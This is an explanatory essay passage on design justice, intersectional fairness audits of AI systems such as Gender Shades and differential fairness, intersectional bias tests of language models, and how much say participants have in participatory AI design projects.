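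Such choices can cost people money. The spirometer, which measures lung capacity, had a "race correction" button because early lung specialists believed that capacity depended on race. *Design Justice* cites the scholar Ruha Benjamin, who explains that when 15,000 asbestos workers sued their employer in 1999, the correction meant Black workers had to show worse lung function than white workers to qualify for compensation.

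Advocates of universal design, an established response to unequal access, try to make products and buildings usable by everyone, as far as possible, for instance by adding sound signals to pedestrian crossings. Costanza-Chock values these gains but argues that any design still suits some people better than others, and that the word "universal" hides the choice of whom to favour. The Inclusive Design Research Centre prefers "one size fits one", meaning systems that adapt to each user. However, companies often personalise their products by tracking people and selling their data. Costanza-Chock has no solution to this dilemma and asks designers to be open about whom they have favoured.

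The argument also applies to A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and keeps the one that performs better. Suppose an American website opens in English. Some Spanish speakers leave, so later tests mostly measure the preferences of English speakers, and English menus win again. Costanza-Chock would compare results across groups such as Black women and white men. If the groups preferred different versions, the team would have to decide openly whose preference to follow.

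*Design Justice* extends this reasoning to AI with a thought experiment about university admissions software, similar to the MIT example that D'Ignazio and Klein borrow. A common fairness test is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in one trait, such as gender, and check whether both get the same decision. Costanza-Chock would first ask what a just intake of students would look like, which the test doesn't address. Costanza-Chock concedes that correcting for past exclusion would often break US anti-discrimination law.

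It is hard to dispute that no design suits everyone equally, but not every difference is an injustice. One of Costanza-Chock's examples is a door with a handle that a small child cannot pull. The door might be badly designed, or it might be keeping the child away from a busy road. To tell which, we need to know what the door is for and what happens to the people it keeps in or out.

### Practices: who gets to design?

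In user-centred design, designers study the intended users and test each version on them. Costanza-Chock argues that this method does not resolve these concerns, because someone still has to choose the users. Companies tend to study the customers they have or want. People whom a product serves badly stay away, so their needs never appear in the next round of tests. Designers also imagine users like themselves. Huff and Cooper found in 1987 that designers of educational software assumed the child was a boy unless told otherwise. More diverse hiring would help, but *Design Justice* cites research in which even diverse teams defaulted to imagining a user from the dominant group.

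Designers who don't have affected people on the team often use substitutes. One is the persona, an invented user with a name, a photograph and a short biography, which may contain only the team's own stereotypes. Another is spending some time in a wheelchair, an exercise that Costanza-Chock says a meta-analysis has discredited. Beginners lack the skills of regular wheelchair users, so they overestimate what disability takes away. Non-disabled designers also tend to think about altering the person's body, when the person may want the building changed instead.

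Disability activists popularised the alternative with the slogan "Nothing about us without us". Costanza-Chock argues that a place on the team is not enough, because a company can still sell people's ideas back to them as a product. *Design Justice* therefore recommends written agreements about who does what, who makes decisions and who owns the product. It also recommends that designers offer their skills to projects a community has already chosen, instead of inviting the community to join theirs. These recommendations add ownership and credit to Arnstein's question about who decides.

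Costanza-Chock supports these proposals with *#MoreThanCode*, a study of American technology practitioners that drew on 109 interviews and eleven focus groups. A funder recalled paying for a tool that helped poor workers claim a tax credit. Many people used the English version, but almost nobody used the Spanish and Vietnamese versions, and the funder did not know why. Early work with speakers of those languages might have revealed the reason. That is plausible, but it is only one case, and we cannot tell from practitioners' memories of failed projects how often community-led projects succeed.

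Another interview suggests a limit to the idea of the designer as facilitator. A team added a voting feature to its text-message system for registering voters, mainly because it could. Text messages are not encrypted, so phone companies could have revealed how people voted. Residents might have pointed out the political danger, but spotting the technical flaw took specialist knowledge. Costanza-Chock writes that community members' experience is "sure to produce" ideas that outsiders would not have. It often does, but a project may still need an expert to tell everyone else that a popular idea is unsafe.

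### Narratives, sites and pedagogies

Costanza-Chock argues that credit, one of the benefits of design, often goes to the wrong people. In the familiar story about Twitter, its co-founder Jack Dorsey explains his idea to colleagues from the top of a playground slide in 2006. *Design Justice* starts the story two years earlier, at protests against the Republican National Convention in New York, where Costanza-Chock was working in an activist newsroom. Hundreds of people there shared news of protests and police movements through TXTMob, a group text-messaging service developed by Tad Hirsch, a graduate student at MIT.

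Hirsch later met a group of activist programmers to discuss what had worked. Some of them worked at Odeo, a podcasting start-up that was running out of money and faced a rival product from Apple. When Odeo's staff pitched ideas for new projects, these programmers presented TXTMob and explained what it would need to reach a wider public. Twitter grew out of that work.

Hirsch says TXTMob "wasn't Twitter", because the Twitter team made important changes that let their service grow and attract investors. He had shared his project freely, and says nobody stole it or owes him money. His account supports sharing the credit more widely, but gives little support to the idea that a company owes its forerunners a share of the profits.

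Costanza-Chock also examines how the way a problem is framed limits the solutions people consider. In 2011 the Gates Foundation launched a competition to reinvent the toilet for the 2.5 billion people without safe sanitation. Entries had to work without water, sewer or electricity connections and cost under five cents per user per day. By 2018, the foundation had put over $200 million into the competition and related research. The winners included expensive machines that superheated faeces, although simple composting toilets already existed.

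*Design Justice* cites the writer Urvashi Prasad, who pointed out that many toilets in Indian slums were badly maintained. Some families also kept their daughters away from shared toilets for fear of harassment. Costanza-Chock argues that improving existing toilets or preventing harassment might have done more than a new design. This may be right, but testing it would require a comparison of costs and benefits, which Costanza-Chock proposes but does not carry out.

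The chapter on sites similarly argues that innovation labs and hackathons attract money and attention, while plenty of design happens elsewhere. Between 1900 and 1947, nurses published their own improvements to medical devices in the *American Journal of Nursing*. Projects at official sites can also duplicate or displace what is already there. At one hackathon, a speaker told participants about seven existing tools for calling Congress, and one of the winning teams built another. In Barcelona, activists occupied a city-run digital workshop after it displaced a food bank in one of the poorest districts.

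Costanza-Chock prefers the DiscoTech, short for "Discovering Technology", a neighbourhood fair that began in Detroit in 2009. Visitors of all ages could learn to set up an internet account or build a computer from recycled parts. The organisers surveyed visitors and used the answers to plan programmes, so residents had some influence over later projects. The organisers went on to run many of these programmes with federal money.

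The final main chapter, on teaching, follows Freire's view that education should lead people to act on the conditions they study. Costanza-Chock's course at MIT pairs students with community organisations. One team worked with City Life/Vida Urbana, a Boston group that fights evictions, and adapted carnival games to teach the public about housing. At a meeting, the class heard a mother describe how she and her daughter had lived in her car. A computer science student said that something must be wrong with a "system" that could do that, using the word in its engineering sense. The episode is good evidence that the student learned something, but it doesn't show much about what the tenants gained.

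### How the book differs from Data Feminism

The two books share much of their theory, and *Design Justice* describes D'Ignazio and Klein's approach to teaching as closely aligned with the Network's principles. They differ mainly in that design justice requires a community to lead, so nobody can practise it alone. D'Ignazio and Klein write for people who work with data, and an analyst could follow much of their advice without a community, by questioning a dataset's categories or crediting the people who compiled it.

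María Salguero's map of killings in Mexico shows how the two approaches differ. D'Ignazio and Klein value it as counterdata. Costanza-Chock's standard would also require asking how much say the victims' families have in the map and who owns it. The map might do poorly by that standard and still help people search for the missing.

D'Ignazio and Klein include community leadership and ownership among several conditions for co-liberation, while Costanza-Chock makes them central to judging any project. Under this stricter standard, professionals cannot call a project a success for its good analysis if they keep control of it. But the standard could also count against useful work for people who have no organisation to lead it.

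### Who may speak for a community?

A rule that the community should lead requires designers to know who the community is. Costanza-Chock accepts that people often use the word "community" too simply, but sees no reason to abandon it. *Design Justice* advises designers to work with community organisations whose leaders come from marginalised groups and are accountable to them. On a project about gentrification, the team might interview landlords, developers and city officials, but it would take direction from an organisation of the residents most at risk of losing their homes.

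Working through an organisation is practical because it can negotiate, sign an agreement and complain when designers ignore it. But the recommended agreements bind designers to the organisation without making the organisation answer to residents, some of whom may never have heard of it or may disagree with its leaders. A designer could ask how many members it has, how it chooses its leaders and whether members can overrule them. *Design Justice* recommends "strong accountability mechanisms" but does not explain how an outsider should judge them.

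Costanza-Chock alone wrote a book about what a movement believes, and an anonymous reviewer of the manuscript pointed out the tension. Costanza-Chock acknowledges it, credits the Network with the key ideas and accepts responsibility for the errors. Costanza-Chock also reproduces the ten principles in full and presents the book's own definition as provisional. Readers can therefore compare the definition with the principles, but they can't tell which of the book's stronger political claims the signatories would endorse.

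The language of *Design Justice* makes this harder. Sandra Braman, who edits the series in which the book appeared, calls it "beautifully written", and the cases are easy to follow. The explanations are often less clear, because Costanza-Chock repeatedly attributes harm to "white supremacist capitalist heteropatriarchy" and settler colonialism together. For example, the scanner's buttons plainly reflect an assumption about gender, but this wording does not help anyone find out whether capitalism had much to do with them. It may also put off readers who would accept the analysis of the scanner but not the politics.

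### What happens when people disagree?

In the toilet competition, a team from Loughborough University found that many people in Ahmedabad, India, wanted a toilet they could sit on, although squat toilets have documented health benefits. Costanza-Chock suspects that sitting toilets appeal partly because wealthy households and the media have made them a mark of success. A designer could pay for a campaign in favour of squatting or build what people asked for, and *Design Justice* calls this "a perhaps unresolvable tension".

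If communities are to lead, the designer should probably explain the health evidence and then accept their choice. Overriding it would make the designer the expert again, which the fifth principle was meant to prevent. But this only works when one person's choice does little harm to others, unlike a toilet that contaminates a neighbour's water.

When groups disagree, Costanza-Chock would give priority to those most disadvantaged by existing arrangements. This settles the gentrification example, in which tenants could lose their homes and developers some profit, but not a case like the US census dispute, in which both sides were marginalised. Such cases require a procedure, for example a vote or a neutral mediator, and the ten principles do not include one.

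### Does it work beyond small projects?

Costanza-Chock writes that efforts to design with overlooked communities "remain small-scale" and cannot change the larger system by themselves. One obstacle is that manufacturers save money by making a single product in large numbers, so they have a strong incentive to suit the most profitable customers and let everyone else adapt.

Costanza-Chock's best answer is the disability movement. Over several decades, American activists used protests, lawsuits and lobbying to win the Americans with Disabilities Act, television captions, and accessibility standards for buildings. *Design Justice* calls for similar pressure on governments, funders and standards bodies to require community involvement. The disability movement shows that a marginalised group can change design across a whole country, but it mostly spread a set of rules. An architect can follow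 a standard for ramps without asking local wheelchair users about the building, so the movement influenced thousands of designs without controlling each one.

Technology from activist groups has also spread without their control. Programmers from RiseUp, a collective that runs email and other services for activists, developed the secure messaging app Signal. In 2016 WhatsApp adopted Signal's encryption method, which came to protect messages for more than 1.5 billion users. This greatly improved privacy but gave neither those users nor the activists a say in how WhatsApp is run.

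Some Network members are trying to work inside large companies. The Design Justice Network's *From the Desks of Principles at Work* (2022) discusses how the principles might apply at a car insurer, and describes a "Trojan Horse approach" of patient organising, in which members avoid the urge to "throw the book at people". Patience may get them a hearing, but customers spread across a country rarely have an organisation that could direct a design or sign an agreement about who owns it. This difficulty is greater for general-purpose models, which affect far more people in far more ways.

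## What does an intersectional analysis of an AI system involve?

An intersectional analysis looks for unnoticed harms by comparing how a system treats people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women, with how it treats others. A fuller analysis also examines the laws, institutions and habits behind any differences. Computer scientists have mostly stopped at the comparison, and critics dispute whether that alone counts as intersectional.

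### The Gender Shades audit

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft's research arm tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. They ran the tests in April and May 2017 on programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

Buolamwini and Gebru needed a more balanced set of photographs than the existing ones. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set, from the US government, and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the government set. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and most of their people have skin tones near the light or dark end of the range. A dermatologist settled each person's skin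 type on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones.

| Group | Share of photographs | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
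| Lighter skin | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker skin | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

The overall error rate weights each group by its share of the photographs. Darker-skinned women account for about 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points in Microsoft's error rate. If the photographs had the same mix of people as the government test set, the same program would have shown an error rate of about 2.2%. Microsoft could then have truthfully advertised nearly 98% accuracy, even though the program misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

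Separate error rates for gender and skin type reveal a problem but understate it. With Face++, the error rate for lighter-skinned women was about 5 percentage points higher than for lighter-skinned men, while darker-skinned men did no worse than lighter-skinned men. If the effects of gender and skin type simply added up, darker-skinned women would have an error rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 34.5%. The same calculation gives 7.7% for Microsoft and 18.8% for IBM, also far below the actual rates.

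The audit could not establish why this happened. Poor photographs are an unlikely explanation, because the South African portraits were consistent in quality and Microsoft's only errors on them were with darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman, but none of the companies had said what data it used. The audit also had to adopt the companies' two gender categories, which the researchers call reductionist. Like the airport scanner, these programs could not classify a nonbinary person correctly.

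In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second test on the same portraits. The three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The contrast suggests that publishing the figures pushed the named companies to improve. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, bad press about such disparities also led major companies to pull back their facial recognition systems.

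### Auditing many groups at once

Four groups are easy to check, but people differ in many more ways than gender and skin type. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) explain the danger of checking each attribute alone. They imagine a population split evenly by race and gender, and a program that approves every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, so separate checks on race and gender would show no disparity, as in *DeGraffenreid*, even though the program rejects every Black woman. The researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

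Their remedy is to set a limit for every group *g*, including the intersecting ones:

(share of the population in *g*) × |overall approval rate − approval rate in *g*| ≤ γ

The vertical bars mean only the size of the gap counts, and γ (gamma) is the most unfairness the auditor will tolerate. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below average, so they score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while women as a whole score zero. A second version of the rule compares false positive rates, such as the share of harmless people a program flags as dangerous.

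Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so twenty attributes produce over a million. To avoid checking them one by one, Kearns and colleagues have the auditor try to predict the program's decisions using only protected attributes, such as race and gender. If a rule predicts the decisions well, the people it picks out form a group that the program treats differently. The researchers proved that finding such a group is as hard as a well-known learning problem that no efficient method is likely to solve in every case. However, ordinary machine-learning methods often solve it well enough on real data.

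The same idea can be used to train a fairer model. One algorithm proposes a model, another searches for the group that model treats worst, and the first adjusts the model in response, over many rounds. Kearns and colleagues tried this on a dataset with 18 protected attributes about crime in American communities. The resulting models had roughly equal false positive rates across the groups the researchers had defined, and still made useful predictions.

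The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, reports research showing that common methods for making models fairer often equalise results for each attribute separately but leave large gaps between intersecting groups.

### Comparing the best- and worst-treated groups

The rule above gives small groups little weight. If a program approves half the population but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of it, that group scores only 0.005. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that minorities are often the people who most need protection. Their alternative, differential fairness, ignores group size and limits the ratio between any two intersecting groups:

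exp(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group A) ÷ P(outcome | group B) ≤ exp(ε)

Here P(outcome | group A) is the probability that someone in group A gets a given outcome, such as a loan, and exp is the exponential function. When ε (epsilon) is zero, all groups have equal chances, and a larger ε allows more inequality. The limit applies to every outcome, including refusal.

Foulds and colleagues adapted the idea from the "80% rule", a US guideline on discrimination. Under the rule, there is evidence of harm if a disadvantaged group's success rate is less than 80% of an advantaged group's. That threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.2231.

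They illustrate their measure with a university's admissions, using figures adapted from a medical study:

| Applicants admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

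The university passes the 80% rule for gender, because gender A's admission rate is 94% of gender B's. It also narrowly passes for race, at 82%. But it fails when the two attributes are combined, because the admission rate for applicants of race 2 and gender B is only 74% of the rate for applicants of race 1 and gender A.

ε is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between groups for any outcome, which here comes from refusals. The university refuses 31.3% of the worst-treated group and 6.9% of the best-treated, a ratio of 4.53, so ε is 1.511. Race alone gives 0.867 and gender alone gives 0.233. This test is stricter than the 80% rule, since even the ε for gender alone slightly exceeds 0.2231.

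The gender totals are also misleading. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because three-quarters of its applicants belong to race 2, which the university admits less often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An official who looked only at gender might try to help the wrong group.

The measure that Kearns and colleagues proposed ranks these groups differently. Applicants of race 2 and gender A score worse than those of race 2 and gender B (0.027 against 0.013), despite their higher admission rate, because there are over three times as many of them. An auditor might prefer this ranking if they are concerned with how many people a system affects, but would prefer differential fairness if they are concerned with how badly it treats anyone.

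With differential fairness, the auditor also does not need to check broader groups separately. The admission rate for a broad group, such as everyone of gender B, is an average of the rates for its subgroups, so it lies between the highest and the lowest. A limit that holds for every intersecting group therefore also holds for the broader groups.

Enforcing the limit usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Foulds and colleagues trained models on records from COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, and reduced the largest ratio between groups from about 2.5 to 1.2. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.6%. On census data about income, the ratio fell only from 8.3 to 5.0, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%.

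Equal outcomes are a good target only if we assume, as Foulds and colleagues do, that groups have similar potential and that most differences in their qualifications or risk come from unfair conditions. Someone who thinks the differences mostly reflect people's choices will not see a low ε as fairer. The researchers offer two weaker versions of the measure for such cases. One compares applicants within each university department, since some departments are harder to get into. The other subtracts the inequality already in the data, so it counts only what the algorithm adds.

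### Groups too small to measure

Both measures depend on estimates for each group, and these become unreliable as groups shrink. Suppose an auditor records five attributes with 2, 5, 3, 2 and 4 categories. They make 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 240 groups, so a test set of 10,000 people leaves about 42 in each, even if they are spread evenly. The usual margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* people is:

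1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For an error rate of 10% in a group of 42 people, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. To narrow the margin to 2 points, the auditor would need about 864 people in each group, or over 207,000 in total. Even then, some groups would be too small because real populations are uneven.

Himmelreich and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example with 2,592 subgroups, where a test set of 10,000 people would leave an average of fewer than four in each. They argue that the problem is moral as well as statistical, because somebody has to decide what to do when the evidence is weak. An auditor who insists on strong proof will miss real harm to small groups, much as the court did in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, but one who accepts weak proof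 will mistake chance differences for unfair treatment. With 240 groups and the usual 95% standard, about 12 would look different by chance even if the system treated everyone alike. Giving small groups less weight makes the statistics more stable, but Himmelreich and colleagues do not accept it as a solution.

Gender Shades avoided the problem by choosing four groups in advance and finding enough people for each. It included about 270 darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7% error rate for them has a margin of error under 6 percentage points. But this approach requires someone to choose the groups.

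The philosopher Youjin Kong argues in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022) that auditors face a dilemma when choosing groups. They can keep splitting groups without end or select some arbitrarily, which allows gerrymandering to return. *Unfairness in AI* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, illustrates the first option by narrowing the group of Black women to those who are also working-class, queer and disabled, and so on until each group contains one person.

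A purely mathematical rule for choosing groups faces this dilemma, but in practice an auditor can choose them for good reasons, such as a history of exclusion or complaints from the people affected. Buolamwini had such a reason, because face-detection software had failed on her own face. Affected communities can tell auditors which groups to examine, even if they never see the statistics.

### Why organisations often lack the data

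An audit by race and gender requires data on both. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners (people who build, study or manage AI systems inside an organisation) and other professionals at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, about whether they had such data. Almost all described access to this data as a major barrier. Companies that collected their own data usually knew people's age and gender, but few knew their race, except in employment, healthcare and some financial services. One product manager reported that colleagues ask "Where's race?" after every assessment. Without data on race, a company can't run even the four-group comparison that made Gender Shades famous.

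One reason is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which gives extra protection to "special" categories of data, including race but not gender or age. The law influenced company practice even though 80% of the interviewees worked in the United States. Few of them thought it completely prohibited collecting data on race, but companies generally preferred to avoid the risk.

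Company procedures add to this caution. A team that wants new data may have to persuade legal and policy staff, and then people outside the company, that measuring fairness justifies the intrusion on privacy. Many companies follow the principle of collecting only the data they need, but that need is hard to prove in advance, because nobody knows whether a product treats groups differently until someone measures it. Several interviewees recalled requests that failed at this point.

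A company could instead guess people's race, for instance from their names or where they live, but interviewees said that colleagues frowned on this too. Privacy laws let people ask what a company knows about them, and lawyers were unsure whether that includes guesses, so a customer might discover that the company had assigned them a race. Outside auditors and firms that sell software to other businesses often had even less access to data, since it belonged to their clients.

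People may also not want a company to classify them. One interviewee described public attitudes to technology as fear, nervousness and a lack of trust. This reluctance can be reasonable, because being counted can endanger people (the paradox of exposure). Andrus and colleagues therefore ask who should hold the data and how people can give meaningful consent, rather than simply recommending that the data be made easier to collect.

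Some companies compromised by recruiting people for paid studies and asking for their consent to record their race. This respects participants' choice and gives auditors reliable labels. But paid studies tend to be small, so auditors may be able to compare only a few groups.

### Intersectional tests of language models

Researchers who test language models often do not need personal records, because they can write an identity into the text. For example, they might change "a woman" to "a Black woman" and see whether the model responds differently.

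*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports such a test of six models. It scores the net bias in each model's decisions, in percentage points, for fifteen combinations of gender and race. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score across races was −2.4 for men and −1.6 for women, so a test of gender alone would show almost no difference. But the scores for women ranged from −11.0 for Hispanic women to +7.2 for Black women.

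The interaction is even clearer in OpenAI's GPT-4o. White men scored −9.3 and white women −10.1, a gender gap of 0.8 points, while Black men scored −3.7 and Black women +7.7, a gap of 11.4 points. Some of the spread among the fifteen groups may be due to chance. The test also treats "Muslim" as a race alongside Asian, Black, Hispanic and white, so it has no clear category for an Asian Muslim woman.

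Adding the same detail can affect two models differently. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted a race into test items about gender and measured performance on a recognition task with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Adding "White" lowered Claude 3.5's score by 0.118, while adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. Either addition raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 0.036. In a separate task, the study used GPT-5.2 to grade the models' text, and its grades agreed with human judgements on the direction of the change in 35 of 40 settings.

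The results also depend on which attributes are combined. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models on multiple-choice questions about people of different races, genders and social classes. When the questions combined race and class, models were more accurate if the right answer fitted a stereotype. When the questions combined race and gender, five of the six models were more accurate if the right answer contradicted a stereotype. A company that tested only one of these combinations could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

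Results also vary with the persona a model is given. *Invisible Influences* (2026) tested five models with different personas and found that GPT-4o's bias varied widely between them, while Llama 4's stayed low and fairly steady. The study used only 160 sentences about intersecting identities, too few to represent many groups or situations.

These tests provide good evidence that single-attribute checks miss differences in language models, but much less evidence about harm, because a score on invented text does not measure how often a model gives someone worse advice or loses them a job. Each test also uses its own measure, which makes the results hard to combine, and companies have since replaced several of the models.

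### Do subgroup statistics miss the point?

Some scholars think even a perfect set of subgroup figures would miss what intersectionality is about. Kong argues that computer scientists study the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, when they should study the intersection of racism and sexism. On this view, institutions disadvantage Black women by treating their race and gender as reasons to exclude or ignore them, and having both identities is not itself a disadvantage. Kong also argues that equal statistics capture only a weak sense of fairness, because fairness involves more than how a system distributes its outcomes.

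In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) looked for this narrowing in 30 papers on AI fairness. They judged each paper against six themes that Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge identify in intersectional thought. Complexity, which computer scientists usually treated as counting more groups, appeared in 97% of the papers, but power appeared in only 53%. Of the 22 papers that cited work on intersectionality, 14 discussed power, compared with 2 of the other 8.

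The 53% is generous, since a paper needed to answer only one of several questions about power, and could do so implicitly. But the sample is small, and only one person read some of the papers. The examples are more persuasive than the percentages. One research team studied "intersectional fairness" by combining two columns of a dataset into a variable called "EthnicMarital". James Foulds and Shimei Pan, two of the researchers who proposed differential fairness, mentioned systems of power in the abstract of another paper but didn't discuss them in the rest of it.

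Ovalle and colleagues also criticise researchers who base their definitions of fairness on anti-discrimination law, as in differential fairness, which draws on the 80% rule. Many of these researchers cite Crenshaw, whose paper explains how that law failed Black women. A system that satisfies the law may still treat them badly. But the admissions example suggests the 80% rule can be useful if an auditor applies it to the combined groups that the court in *DeGraffenreid* refused to consider.

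Defenders of measurement can reply that people have to detect a harm before they can explain it. Before Gender Shades, a customer could not have learned from the companies' documentation that the programs misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. The critics largely accept this. Ovalle and colleagues write that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright", and Kong does not want researchers to abandon categories altogether.

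Explanations that appeal to social structures also need evidence. Kong suggests that datasets contained few Black women partly because the workers who collected the images thought of white men as typical humans, and because engineering teams with few Black women did not notice the gap. Both explanations are plausible, but Gender Shades tested neither. A company that accepted them might hire a more diverse team and find that its program still fails on the same faces.

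Still, a system can have equal error rates across groups and add to an existing injustice. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation which found that American police were more likely to stop Black people and run face recognition searches on them. If a program wrongly matched 1% of the people police ran searches on, whatever their race, but police ran searches on Black people three times as often as on others, Black people would be three times as likely to be falsely matched. Checking the program's error rates would not reveal this inequality, because it comes from how the police use the program.

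Statistics can show that a group fares worse, and a study of institutions can help explain why and help decide whether to use the system at all. The statistics alone are more accurately called "subgroup fairness", because calling them intersectional suggests that someone has also studied the institutions.

### Examining the institutions behind the numbers

Klein and D'Ignazio want both parts done before a company releases a general-purpose model. They adopt the legal scholar Mari Matsuda's advice to "ask the other question". Someone who has found racial bias, for example, would then ask how gender or class might be involved.

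*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020) draws partly on *Data Feminism* to turn this kind of advice into a procedure for researchers who work with language data. Researchers first list everyone with a stake in the project: the research team, the people who produced the data, the institutions that provide access to it, the people it describes and the people who will use it. They then note who has power in that setting and who lacks it. This may change for the same person from one setting to another, so researchers need to redo the list for each project.

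Next, the researcher and representatives of all five groups work out whom or what the project includes, whom or what it leaves out, what it will count as knowledge, and who can act or gain power through it. If some of these people are unavailable, the researcher instead writes a "data biography", which records who owns the data, who collected it, and when, where, how and why they collected it. For a face dataset, this might reveal that the collectors chose images of celebrities, most of whom were white men.

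Havens and colleagues began applying the procedure to descriptions in archive catalogues. It is slower than computing an error rate, and two teams could follow it and reach different conclusions. However, it covers choices made before there was a model to test. The researchers recommend starting from the perspective of people whom the dominant group usually excludes, then giving each group's contributions equal weight. This lets participants contribute but doesn't necessarily give them the power to decide, because the researcher still weighs the contributions.

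## How much influence do participants have in practice?

In most AI projects that researchers have surveyed, participants give their views and someone else decides. Participants rarely help choose a system's purpose, and they almost never get the chance to stop the system. Communities have had real power to make decisions in a few projects, mostly small ones outside large companies.

### Work, consultation and justice

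People use "participation" for very different arrangements. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviews several attempts to classify them. One, by the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work means supplying labour or data that a system needs, for example by labelling training images. In consultation, designers ask people for their views, usually at moments the designers choose. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which affected communities share power over the project.

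Sloane and colleagues accuse organisations of participation-washing, which means presenting consultation or unpaid labour as shared control. For instance, a company might ask its users to rate a chatbot's answers and then advertise the chatbot as designed with its community. The ratings may well improve the product, but the users have worked for the company without gaining any say in the design. Drawing on the same paper, Klein and D'Ignazio also warn that researchers often don't know how much participation costs and may bring people in too late to affect the result.

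Abeba Birhane and colleagues sort projects by the organisers' aim: to improve an algorithm's performance, to improve the process of building it, or to explore a question together with a group. Sloane and colleagues' typology instead describes the terms on which people take part. A team could sincerely want to explore a question with residents and still keep every decision to itself. Birhane and colleagues also distinguish inclusion from participation, since someone can belong to a group and never vote, write or act in it.

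### Eighty projects that called themselves participatory

To find out how much say participants had, Delgado and colleagues collected 80 papers, mostly from computing conferences, whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. For each project, they asked why it involved people, what was open to discussion, who took part and how. They graded the answers on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the project, much like a shortened Arnstein's ladder.

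| What happened in the project | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model | 8 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
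| Participants discussed early on how they would take part | 0 |

Participants who shape the interface might comment on how a system explains its outputs. Those who shape the model have a say in more important choices, such as which facts about a person it uses, what its developers train it to maximise, and what score triggers a decision. Someone who can improve the wording of a loan refusal but can't change the threshold for refusing has little influence over who gets a loan.

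Delgado and colleagues found no cases of participants ruling out AI, partly because they searched for papers about designing AI systems. A team that listened to residents and dropped the idea would probably not have appeared in their search. But the search method doesn't explain why so few projects let participants discuss the purpose of a system that the team did intend to build.

Project leads often chose participants casually. In 47 projects, they picked people whose background they presumed to be relevant, or took whoever was available or volunteered. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects found participants through relationships with community groups. Most projects that collected people's preferences did so once, with a survey, an interview or a workshop, after the team had decided what the system was for.

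Delgado and colleagues also interviewed twelve of the papers' authors, seven of them academics, and many had wanted to do more. One regretted starting with people who were easy to contact and leaving out the groups the project was meant to benefit. Another wanted participants to have the "actual ability to choose a product direction and move it", but had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would change their plans in response to participants.

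Time was the most common obstacle. An industry researcher admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Academics had to publish quickly, find money for their students and fit projects into a semester, all of which made it harder to get to know a community slowly. One had started a multi-year project hoping that outside funding would come later. If such funding runs out, researchers may have to leave the community partway through.

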